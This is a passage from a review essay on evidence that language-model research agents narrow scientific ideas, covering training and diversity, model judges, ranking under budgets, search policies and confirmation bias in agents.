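Both versions went through the same kinds of training, but on different data. The Think version learned to imitate answers from just two other models. The Instruct version started as a copy of this narrowed model and then trained on answers from a wider range of sources. It typically recovered about 40% of the lost diversity. So the training data probably matters as much as the method, although continuing to train a narrowed model may also have had an effect.

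This also suggests that models from different companies could pick up the same habits if developers train them on answers from the same few existing models. But companies also train on much of the same public text, so we can't tell from the similarity alone which stage of training caused it.

Varied wording can make the narrowing hard to notice. On a story-writing task, the Think version used a much more varied vocabulary than the original model, but the diversity of meaning in its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who skimmed a list of its ideas might overestimate how varied they were.

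Written reasoning does not seem to fix the problem. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think version answer without reasoning first, its diversity stayed about the same and its accuracy fell. Chen and colleagues found that turning reasoning on made the problem worse for research ideas. It raised the share of ideas that connected separate lines of work from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two results are compatible, since the experiments used different models, tasks and measures.

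There is therefore fairly good evidence that post-training reduces the general variety of models' answers, but not yet that it narrows the scientific hypotheses they propose. Pretraining may still determine which ideas a model's answers centre on. A model that has only been pretrained could give many different answers that all stay within the consensus, and post-training could then halve that variety without removing any unconventional hypotheses. None of these experiments asked such a model for scientific hypotheses and compared them with human ones, so the effect of the consensus prior on what models propose remains mostly untested.

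The papers that an agent reads can also narrow its ideas. In their survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) warn that similarity-based search tools tend to lead models towards topics that already have a large literature. They cite work in which better search results made the output less diverse. But in Tang and Yang's experiment, the frameworks with search moved further from the seed papers than the single prompt did. Search might take an agent away from its five seed papers but towards other topics that are well represented in the database.

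Part of the narrowing also comes from how people run the agents. *IdeaTaste* measured diversity partly as the weighted share of a proposal's content that no similar proposal in its group repeated. For agents using K2 Horizon, an open model from the Institute of Foundation Models, this share was 49% in machine learning systems when they could choose any topic. It rose to 83% when each agent was assigned a topic, close to the 85% for human papers. The human figure comes from 5,188 papers and the agents' from 300 proposals, so the human authors had more chances to repeat each other, and the true gap is probably larger. Both conditions used the same model, so training alone can't explain the low diversity without assigned topics. Assigning topics barely changed how often the agents' ideas matched human papers, which rose from 0.9% to 1.2%, compared with 13.6% for the human papers themselves.

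## Experiments on how models judge unusual ideas

After a model proposes a hypothesis, another model often decides whether it is worth testing. A judge biased against unusual hypotheses would remove whatever variety the first model produced. Most experiments have found instead that models approve far too many ideas. But even when a judge approves almost everything, an unusual idea can still be left without the budget for an experiment.

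### What scientists thought of models' hypotheses

In the largest study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao and colleagues contacted the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each preprint's scientific puzzle, background and hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed their own hypotheses after reading only the puzzle and background. Each scientist received five of these, chosen to differ in meaning, and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. In total, 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them contributed 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

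The models rarely proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. When a field expects an effect, a null hypothesis is one of the simplest unconventional hypotheses. Authors proposed one in 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the papers where authors proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did.

Some of the authors had probably seen preliminary results before they proposed a null, which gave them an advantage over the models. But the gap remained when models could read the paper's introduction or search the web. Models that had only been pretrained did not consistently propose more nulls than versions trained to follow instructions, so for this one kind of hypothesis, the literature is a likelier cause of the gap than post-training.

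The models did better on overall variety. Hypotheses from ordinary chat models closely resembled each other, but those from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were about as varied as the authors' own. Tang and Yang found less varied ideas, but their agents chose their own questions, whereas here people and models worked on the same fixed puzzle. The measure of variety also relies on embeddings, which can be very similar for "A affects B" and "A does not affect B". A set of hypotheses could therefore look as varied as the human set and still contain no claims of absence.

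The scientists themselves preferred probable hypotheses to novel ones. In a statistical model of their willingness to pursue a hypothesis, rated probability had a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue any of the models' hypotheses, regardless of how they rated them.

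Bao and colleagues describe this as risk aversion. Some of it is good sense, since testing a more probable hypothesis is worth more if the possible rewards are equal. Novelty also had a positive coefficient, so the scientists did not penalise it. The survey can't show whether they gave it too little weight, because nobody tested the hypotheses. The scientists also knew that a model had written the hypotheses. They were thinking about their own time and equipment, so a reviewer spending someone else's budget might choose differently.

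### Judges that approve almost everything

Bao and colleagues also asked three models to rate the hypotheses on the same scales: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any scale. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The models rated nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

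Newer models have surpassed all three of these judges, and more recent results look better. *IdeaScientist* (2026) compared judges with two experts on 50 proposals written by nine automated systems. The three best judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, and the two experts correlated with each other at 0.56. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an average of two people is less noisy than one person. A third expert who agreed with each of the first two as well as they agreed with each other would correlate with their average at about 0.63. The judges fall a little short of that, and 50 proposals is a small sample. The systems may also have differed a lot in quality, which would make their proposals easier to tell apart than five hypotheses about one puzzle.

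In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can reject a flawed plan before anyone runs it. They took papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. They kept 641 proposals whose reviewers agreed that the work was sound and 458 whose reviewers agreed that it was not. Soundness here means that the experiments can properly test the hypothesis, whether or not the hypothesis is novel or true. Twelve models judged each proposal twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a strict prompt that told them to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong.

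| | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary prompt | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Average of 12 models, strict prompt | 36.2% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 74.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4, strict prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary prompt | 97.2% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 66.4% | 27.8% |

The strict prompt mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. If half of an agent's proposals are sound, then at the average approval rates a rejected proposal has a 24% chance of being sound under the ordinary prompt and a 44% chance under the strict one, which is barely better than chance. An agent with such a strict filter would drop many good ideas while learning almost nothing about them. Under the strict prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 did better than average, at 32%, but GPT-5.4 rejected every sound proposal. Newer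 models from both companies have since replaced these two.

The reviewers who supplied the labels had read whole papers, including the results, so it seems unfair to compare their judgments with those of models that saw only a plan. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. With the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so these labels contain errors too.

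The models respond to what a proposal contains. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments were severely mismatched to the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models can apparently catch gross flaws while missing subtle ones. The benchmark doesn't separate conventional proposals from unconventional ones, so it can't show which kind a strict prompt harms more.

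### How ranking prunes what scoring approves

These judges score generously, but that protects an unusual idea only if the pipeline tests everything above a threshold. A model that gives nearly every hypothesis a 7 out of 9 would let almost all of them past a threshold of 5. An agent with 100 hypotheses and money for five experiments, however, will drop 95 of them whatever scores they get. Adding two points to every score wouldn't change which five it tests, because only the order matters.

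*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores and rankings with those of human reviewers on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The reviewers' scores, on a scale from 1 to 6, had a standard deviation of about 0.8. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, gave higher scores on average, with a standard deviation of only about 0.3. Its ranking was still somewhat informative, since its rank correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, not far below the 0.24 between reviewers. Its correlation with members of the final selection panel was 0.14, far below the 0.38 between panel members.

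*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.33 between the same model's ratings and experts' ratings of 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994. The correlation fell to 0.24 when the model read the full proposals instead of titles and summaries. Both studies used models small enough to run on a funder's own computers, so their results probably understate what the best current models can do. The British study also gave the models only two sections of each application.

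A narrow spread of scores does no harm if the judge still ranks ideas correctly, because the best ones still get funded. But it makes any small bias unrelated to quality matter more. Suppose the judge marks unconventional applications down by 0.3 points, and the budget covers the top tenth. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, an unconventional application's chance of funding falls from 10% to 4.9%. If the standard deviation is 0.3, it falls to 1.1%. Nobody has measured such a penalty in this model, and a judge that compresses its scores might also apply a smaller penalty. But a penalty of 0.3 points would be easy to overlook when all the scores mean "good".

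Unlike a consistent penalty on unconventional ideas, random error causes good conventional and unconventional ideas to be dropped equally often. For example, if two ideas have the same score, something arbitrary, such as their position in the list, may decide which one gets tested. Thelwall and colleagues reduced ties by averaging up to ten scores from slightly different prompts, which separates an application that always gets a 4 from one that sometimes gets a 5. But averaging leaves any consistent penalty in place and makes the ranking reflect it more reliably.

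Human funders have the same difficulty when scores bunch together. Bulla and Mikula report that only about 5% of proposals for a European Union fellowship now score below the 70% quality threshold, down from about 20% in earlier years. They link the change to applicants writing with language models, and argue that funding decisions now resemble a lottery. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research*, an Austrian programme for unconventional research uses an actual lottery after experts decide which proposals are good enough, to choose among those the experts find hard to rank.

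A weak correlation between a judge's scores and experts' scores can also mean that most of the experts' favourite ideas go untested. Suppose the correlation is 0.35, both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the agent tests the judge's top tenth of ideas. It would then test about 24% of the ideas in the experts' own top tenth, compared with 10% if it chose at random. A second expert whose scores correlate at 0.56 with the first's would pick about 36% of the first expert's top tenth, so people working alone would also miss most of each other's favourites.

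### Which ideas lose in the ranking

*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether judges mark down unconventional work. The researchers had nine models with public weights review finished papers, then compared the scores with the papers' later citations. The models' average scores ranged from about 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, and the models made their largest errors on the papers that human reviewers had rated lowest.

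One of their comparisons used the disruption index. It divides later papers into those that cite a work but none of its references (*a*), those that cite both (*b*), and those that cite only its references (*c*), and equals

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

If 10 later papers cite only the work, 30 cite both the work and its references, and 60 cite only the references, the index is −0.2. A value near 1 means later researchers cite the work instead of what came before it.

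Human reviewers and models both tended to give lower scores to more disruptive papers. The correlation between disruption and score was −0.09 for the humans and −0.21 for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that showed the strongest effect of the nine models. Disruption accounts for only about 4% of the variation in that model's scores. If the scores and the disruption index followed a bell curve, a paper one standard deviation more disruptive than average would have about a 6% chance of being in the top tenth of the model's scores and an 8% chance of being in the top tenth of the humans' scores, compared with roughly 10% for an average paper.

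Some of the penalty may be justified. The index measures how later papers cite a work, not whether the work is correct, and a paper can score highly because its reference list was poorly chosen. The same model also identified highly cited papers about as well as human reviewers did. Given one paper that became one of the top 1% most cited in its field and one that did not, the model would rate the first higher about 60% of the time, compared with 57% for the reviewers.

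Akella and colleagues also compared the scores with measures of how unusual a paper's combinations of cited journals were. Human scores correlated at −0.13 with conventionality, so reviewers slightly favoured less conventional papers, while the models' correlations were mostly between 0.05 and 0.15. The separate novelty measure gave −0.10 for humans and about 0.04 to 0.10 for most models. In its standard form, a lower value on that measure means a more unusual combination, so here too people probably leaned towards novelty and models towards familiarity. These effects are weak and the models date from 2025, but the results are consistent with the concern that automated agents would drop unconventional hypotheses too early.

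Studies of written reviews seem to contradict this. *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, with human experts on nearly 700 rejected ICLR submissions. The models often praised a paper's novelty but criticised a lack of it much less often than the experts did. Newer models have surpassed all eight, but *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that several more recent model families still praise the originality of a paper's problem more often than human reviewers do.

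A model that favours novelty can still put unconventional ideas at a disadvantage in a ranking if it praises almost every idea and doesn't mark down familiar ones. A human reviewer might give an unusual idea 7 and a routine one 5, having taken off two points because others have done it before. Without that deduction, both ideas get 7, and the routine one may rank higher because its methods are better established.

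Judges may also mistake a familiar style for novelty. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) reconstructed 1,434 research questions from 746 recent computer science papers. Six models read the earlier work behind each question and proposed five questions of their own. Two strong judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then scored all the questions, first separately and then side by side.

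Scoring questions side by side can reveal a preference that separate scoring hides. The table compares GPT-5.5's best question with the one from the paper on non-obviousness, meaning whether a question goes beyond what an expert would immediately think of. A win or a loss depends on both judges' scores.

| | GPT-5.5 wins | Tie | GPT-5.5 loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions scored separately | 27.2% | 59.1% | 13.7% |
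| Questions scored side by side | 49.1% | 36.8% | 14.1% |

Ties became much less common while the share of losses hardly changed, so nearly all the former ties became wins for the model's questions. Part of this advantage comes from the design, because the model had five attempts and the paper supplied only one question. If all six questions were equally likely to be judged best and ties were impossible, one of the model's five would win 83% of the time.

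Two human experts compared GPT-5.5's best question with the paper's in 50 cases, without knowing which was which. One preferred the paper's question in 78% of cases and the other in 56%, while Gemini preferred GPT-5.5's in 82%. The experts agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so non-obviousness is partly a matter of taste. They complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were framed as research gaps but were narrow and too close to the background papers. A judge that rewards this framing might overlook a hypothesis that rejects the background papers instead of filling a gap in them, though Sinhahajari and colleagues did not test that.

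Bao and colleagues found a similar preference in older judge models. DeepSeek R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the authors' own hypotheses 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them averages of 6.67 and 4.36. If an agent compares only its own ideas, this inflation raises all their scores and may not affect their order. It matters when a scientist adds an unconventional idea to the agent's list and the agent decides which idea to test first.

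### Training a judge on experts' ratings

Researchers can also train a judge to predict what experts would say. Bao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. They converted the scientists' ratings into pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently, and trained the model to give each hypothesis a score *s*. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, which they adapted, the predicted probability that the scientist rated hypothesis A above hypothesis B is

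1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the scientists' choices. The model learns more from pairs with a large gap in ratings. This is called a reward model because developers often use such scores to reward another model during training.

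| Pairs in which the judge agreed with the scientist | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each hypothesis | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Best of three existing reward models | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The o4-mini judge could do worse than guessing, which would get 50%, because it often gave both hypotheses nearly the same score. When language models compared two hypotheses directly, they agreed with the scientist in 53% to 61% of pairs, but rewording the question without changing its meaning could change their choice.

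For comparison, Bao and colleagues calculated that two independent reviewers at academic conferences agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time. The trained judges exceed that figure, but the comparison is loose because the conference reviewers judged whole papers by different people, while the trained judges predicted one scientist's ratings of short hypotheses about that scientist's own subject.

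Such a judge might also copy experts' caution, depending partly on which ratings it is trained on. Bao and colleagues trained theirs on ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability, but not willingness to pursue, so an agent's designer could decide how much weight to give each. An agent that instead ranked hypotheses by how willing scientists would be to pursue them would reproduce scientists' preferences. Based on the survey's coefficients, a hypothesis that scientists rated one point less probable would need to be about 2.6 points more novel to appeal to them equally.

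Changing the weights would not remove every kind of caution. A judge trained on American geologists' ratings in 1930 would have learned that continental drift was improbable, and the better it predicted those ratings, the more confidently it would have repeated the mistake. Giving more weight to novelty would promote every novel hypothesis, including the wrong ones. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their model encodes "current taste" and would need recalibration as fields change. They did not test the hypotheses it ranks low, so we can't tell whether it undervalues unconventional ones.

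The scientists were also willing to give low scores, unlike the untrained judges. A judge that learned to do this would waste less of the budget on weak ideas and leave more for the rest. So training on experts' ratings could help some unconventional hypotheses while making the agent more likely to dismiss those that contradict what experts believe.

### Using several judges

An agent could have several models rate each idea and keep any that at least one rates highly. This works best if the models make different mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They checked whether each criticism was correct, important and well supported. Criticisms from GPT-5.2 passed all three checks 60.0% of the time, compared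 with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Models can evidently find real problems even if their overall scores are too generous.

The AI reviewers' criticisms also overlapped more. Two different models shared 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, even though the three models came from three different companies. Most of the models' criticisms still differed, and roughly a quarter raised issues that no human had mentioned. A second model is therefore worth consulting, but it's a weaker safeguard than a second human reviewer.

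Two judges can also give different reasons and still rank the same idea last. Kim and colleagues compared criticisms rather than decisions, and every paper in their sample had eventually been published. Their figures therefore provide little evidence of how often a second model would rank an unconventional idea high enough to test when the first had not.

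## Experiments on agents that test and revise hypotheses

An agent can still drop an idea after choosing it for testing, because the first results determine how much more budget the idea gets. Most experiments on this step come from machine learning, where a test takes minutes or hours. In these experiments, agents mistakenly give up on some ideas after one weak result and hold on to others through repeated failures.

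### Three rules for choosing the next test

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of search policy in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. Their agents entered Kaggle competitions, in which people try to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. An agent first drafts a few programs. It then repeatedly picks an earlier program, asks a language model to repair it, improve it or combine it with another, and scores the result on validation data, which the program did not train on.

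Greedy search, which Weco AI's agent AIDE uses, always picks the program with the highest score so far. Evolutionary search keeps a fixed number of programs, picks higher-scoring ones more often, and replaces the worst with new ones. Tree search starts from the first node and moves down, choosing a branch at each fork by nearly the same bandit rule as before, which adds a bonus to the average score of rarely tested options. A constant, *c*, multiplies the bonus, so a higher *c* favours exploration.

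The choice of search policy made little difference. Each agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor for each of 22 competitions, and Toledo and colleagues counted how often it did well enough to earn a medal. When they kept AIDE's prompts and replaced greedy search with tree or evolutionary search, the agents did no better, and changing *c* from 0 to 0.75 had only a marginal effect. Improving the prompts while keeping greedy search raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%, and then switching to tree search raised it to about 47%.

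A likely reason is that a search policy can only choose where the language model starts. If the model writes much the same program from every starting point, visiting neglected branches makes little difference. The better prompts showed the model its previous attempts from the same starting point, partly so that it would try something different. *AIRA_2* (2026) treats fixed prompts as a bottleneck for the same reason and replaces them with agents that reason and run code over many steps.

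Agents also dropped good programs because the programs' scores were noisy. The competitions score submissions on separate test data that the agents can't see. If the agents had submitted the program with the best test score among those they had already written, their medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher.

For tree and evolutionary search, choosing the final program by test score recovered everything the agents lost by relying on validation scores. For greedy search it recovered only a little over 60%, so following misleading validation scores had also kept greedy agents from writing some of the better programs. These figures probably overstate the loss, because the best of many test scores is partly luck. Still, keeping several finalists seems a simple precaution. Submitting the top three programs by validation score and counting the best raised performance by about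 10%.

### When greedy search stalls

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on 18 machine learning research problems, such as protecting privacy or learning from few examples. All the agents used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and each could run 100 experiments per attempt. The table gives the average improvement over the starting method, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best possible scores. It includes a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, which Zou and colleagues built afterwards.

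| Agent | Search policy | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy, then several branches | 0.208 |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | Best-first tree | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Greedy tree with repairs | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist, version 1 | Separate ideas in parallel | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Tree with exploration bonus | 0.132 |

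Autoresearch discards any change that doesn't immediately improve the validation score, yet it nearly tied for first place among the original six agents. It did best on problems where small changes often helped, and fell to sixth of the seven agents on problems where most changes failed. AdaptiveSearch starts the same way, but after a long run without improvement it returns to several of its best earlier programs and develops them in turn.

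A greedy agent would also drop a slow-starting unconventional idea at the first change that brought no gain. The evidence that greedy search does worse where gains are rare is preliminary. Zou and colleagues divided the problems into the two kinds after seeing the results, and tested AdaptiveSearch on the same 18 problems that inspired it. Its lead of 0.015 is also small compared with how much scores varied between attempts.

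An agent that rewrote its own code arrived at a similar solution. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with a simplified, greedy version of AIDE. Over eight days, their system proposed 99 rewrites of this agent and accepted seven that raised its average score on held-out data. On one programming task, nearly every solution by the original agent descended from a single draft. The final version uses a bandit rule to divide its work among five strategies, including a conservative one and an aggressive rewrite. Every five steps, it also develops the best program so far under a different strategy.

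On all four outside benchmarks, the final version matched or beat an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The improvement can't be attributed to the new search policy alone, because the rewrites also shortened the agent's prompts, in some cases by a factor of 50, which left more of the budget for experiments. On a weather-forecasting task, the final version and an earlier rewrite reached nearly the same solution in every run, while the original agent's results varied widely. Agreement between agents doesn't necessarily mean that they explored too little.

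Designers can put a search policy in the prompt or in the code around the model. *GEAR* (2026), which keeps a population of programs instead of a single best one, tried both. When the prompt told the model to switch between programs and combine them, the model could skip these steps, whereas a fixed controller enforced them. A controller can therefore assign a different program to a model that might otherwise keep returning to the same idea despite instructions to explore.

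How designers reward an agent could also affect whether it pursues unconventional hypotheses. Suppose one kind of idea adds 1 point nine times out of ten, and another adds 20 points 3% of the time. Their average gains are 0.9 and 0.6, so a model trained on the average reward per idea would learn to propose the first kind. But a laboratory that tested 100 independent ideas of the second kind would have a 95% chance of at least one 20-point gain. Srikanth and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring only the one solution an agent returned at the end of its search, so failed experiments lowered the agent's score only by using up the budget. However, their system changed the agent's code and did not train the model.

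### Variety in the first ideas

Researchers disagree about whether varied ideas help an agent. An earlier version of the benchmark by Zou and colleagues, *FML-bench* (2025), covered eight problems and found that agents with more varied solutions tended to improve more. In the 2026 version, the correlation between final performance and the number of distinct groups of solutions was only 0.01. Agents did slightly better if they moved far from the starting program in a few consistent directions. In both versions, the agents also differed in other parts of their design, which may have hidden or created an effect of variety.

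Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, did run such an experiment. They first analysed about 11,000 agent runs on 75 Kaggle competitions. The agents used six language models and two main designs, and the runs contained roughly 1.2 million programs and took 264,000 hours of processor time. For each run, they looked at up to the first five ideas and recorded which type of model the agent planned to train, such as a neural network for images or a set of decision trees.

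They measured diversity as the entropy of these choices, which rises as an agent spreads its ideas more evenly over more types. Agents with higher entropy won more medals. The stronger language models planned an average of 3.5 different types in their first five ideas, compared with 2.8 for the weaker ones. This correlation could simply mean that better models know more methods.

For the controlled experiment, Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran one model, DeepSeek R1, ten times on each of 22 competitions. They showed all agents their earlier drafts. They told the normal agents to vary their approach and propose increasingly complex ideas, and told the other agents to propose ideas similar to their earlier drafts instead. The normal agents planned at most two types of model in 40% of competitions, compared with 70% for the other agents. The other agents' medal rate was 6.9 points lower with greedy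 search and 8.4 points lower with tree search.

About half of that fall came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The less varied agents kept trying to use a language model called T5, failed to get it working, and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to fall back on. Much of the benefit of variety therefore came from protecting agents against their own coding failures, and this protection should matter less as models get better at programming. The experiment only reduced variety below its usual level, so it doesn't show that agents would gain from more variety than usual.

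An agent can show this kind of variety without being open to a rejected theory. It can get a high entropy score by choosing evenly among textbook methods, such as neural networks and decision trees. An agent working on Kaggle problems also has little reason to reject an odd method in advance, since it can find out within hours whether the method predicts better. The experiment supports keeping several approaches under consideration, but someone still has to make sure that one of them contradicts the consensus.

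### How agents respond to contrary evidence

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined what agents do with the results they get, using more than 25,000 runs in eight areas of science. Some tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, mainly required following a procedure correctly. Others required discovering something hidden, such as which ions a sample contained or how a circuit's parts were connected. The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, all of which newer models have surpassed.

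Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each step in the agents' written records, for example as stating a hypothesis, testing it, gathering evidence or updating a belief. It also marked which steps depended on which, so the researchers could search for patterns.

| Pattern | Share of records |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
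| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent used several independent tests on one hypothesis | 7% |

On the tasks that required finding something hidden, agents left evidence unused in 60% of records and made untested claims in 63%.

An agent that ignored one result out of twenty still counts towards the 68%. The 26% is a share of all records, not of refutations, and an agent whose first hypothesis was correct had no reason to revise it. The study has no human baseline. A chemist might also leave many measurements unused, though we would expect a chemist to notice a result that ruled out the favoured answer.

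On the two hardest kinds of chemical identification, an agent had a less than 5% chance of succeeding in every one of four to six attempts. When attempts are this unreliable, a single failure is weak evidence that the hypothesis behind it was wrong. Giving agents the opening steps of a successful run helped with some routine tasks, but on the harder ones they improved only when they received almost the entire solution.

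Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that redesigning the scaffold, the software around the language model, can't repair these habits, so the language model itself has to reason better. In their statistical model of which runs succeeded, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

That conclusion goes further than the 1.5% can support. The study compared only two scaffolds, both simple loops in which the model calls a tool and reads the result. Neither kept a list of rival hypotheses or reserved part of the budget for them. Toledo and colleagues gained almost six points by changing prompts with the same model, and the rewrites by Srikanth and colleagues changed only the scaffold. The 41.4% also concerns task success, so it doesn't measure how much of an agent's stubbornness comes from its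 model.

### Testing a favourite idea in order to confirm it

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, studied stubbornness in a much simpler setting. They adapted a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. People proposed other sets of three numbers and learned whether each set fitted. Many guessed a rule such as "even numbers going up by two" and tested only examples that obeyed it, like 8, 10, 12. The real rule was any three increasing numbers, so those examples always fitted. A set like 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake. Of 29 people, 6 gave the right rule on their first attempt and 21 eventually found it.

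Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models up to 45 turns to find hidden rules of various kinds. They measured the ratio of tests that contradicted the model's current guess to tests that agreed with it. They also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One, "think in opposites", was to reverse a property of the model's last example. The other, "dual goal", was to find two rules, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't. The table averages the results for the six models that reasoned at length before answering and the five that did not.

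| | Ordinary prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules found, with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Rules found, without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Contradicting tests per agreeing test, with reasoning | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

With an ordinary prompt, the reasoning models ran about three tests against their guess for every ten in its favour, a ratio of about 0.3. In Wason's experiment, the ratio was 0.24 for people whose first answer was wrong and 1.79 for those who got it right the first time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 73% of its rules, and 72% of people eventually found Wason's rule. The comparison is rough because the models had different rules and limits, but it gives no reason to think that only machines have confirmation bias.

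Testing examples that fit a guess is sometimes useful, because one of them can fail and refute the guess if the real rule is narrower. Most of the rules in this experiment were broad, so such tests were less useful than they might be elsewhere. Reasoning also made models more successful without increasing the share of tests that contradicted their guess, so confirmation bias explains only part of the failures. Even so, a short instruction helped the reasoning models considerably, which counts against the view that only a better model can fix these habits. The researchers also trained models on examples of the improved behaviour, and the benefit carried over to a different discovery game and to correcting mistakes in mathematics.

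### How a favourite takes budget from its rivals

An agent that keeps testing one hypothesis for too long will usually drop others too early, because they all share a limited number of tests. Suppose an agent has 20 tests for ten hypotheses, and each test detects a true hypothesis 60% of the time. The agent's favourite hypothesis fails its first four tests. If the agent drops it then, 16 tests remain for the nine rivals, enough to test seven of them twice and two of them once. If one of the rivals is true, the agent has a 79% chance of detecting it on average. If the agent instead uses 12 tests in total on the favourite, eight rivals get one test each, the ninth gets none, and the chance falls to 53%.

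This agent gives up too slowly on its favourite hypothesis and too quickly on the rivals, so looking at only one of these would give a misleading picture. The agents that kept failing with T5 followed this pattern, and so did the greedy version of AIDE when it built nearly everything on one draft. Such an agent needs a limit on how much work it can put into one idea before trying the others, rather than more persistence with every idea.

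Unconventional hypotheses would be neglected most if agents usually start out favouring the consensus view. That is likely, but neither Ríos-García and colleagues nor Jhaveri and colleagues measured it. An agent could also become attached to an eccentric idea and neglect a sound conventional one.

### What efficient experiments can show

The newest models are much better at choosing experiments than the ones in most of these studies. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100 GPU. At least two human experts attempted each problem, 24 in all, and the models were compared with the best expert attempt at each problem.

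Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, meaning it would reach the same score in less than half the computing time. The size of this lead is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores have continued to double about every 15 months, as in earlier years. Recent models have evidently improved more in speed than in the quality of their final results.

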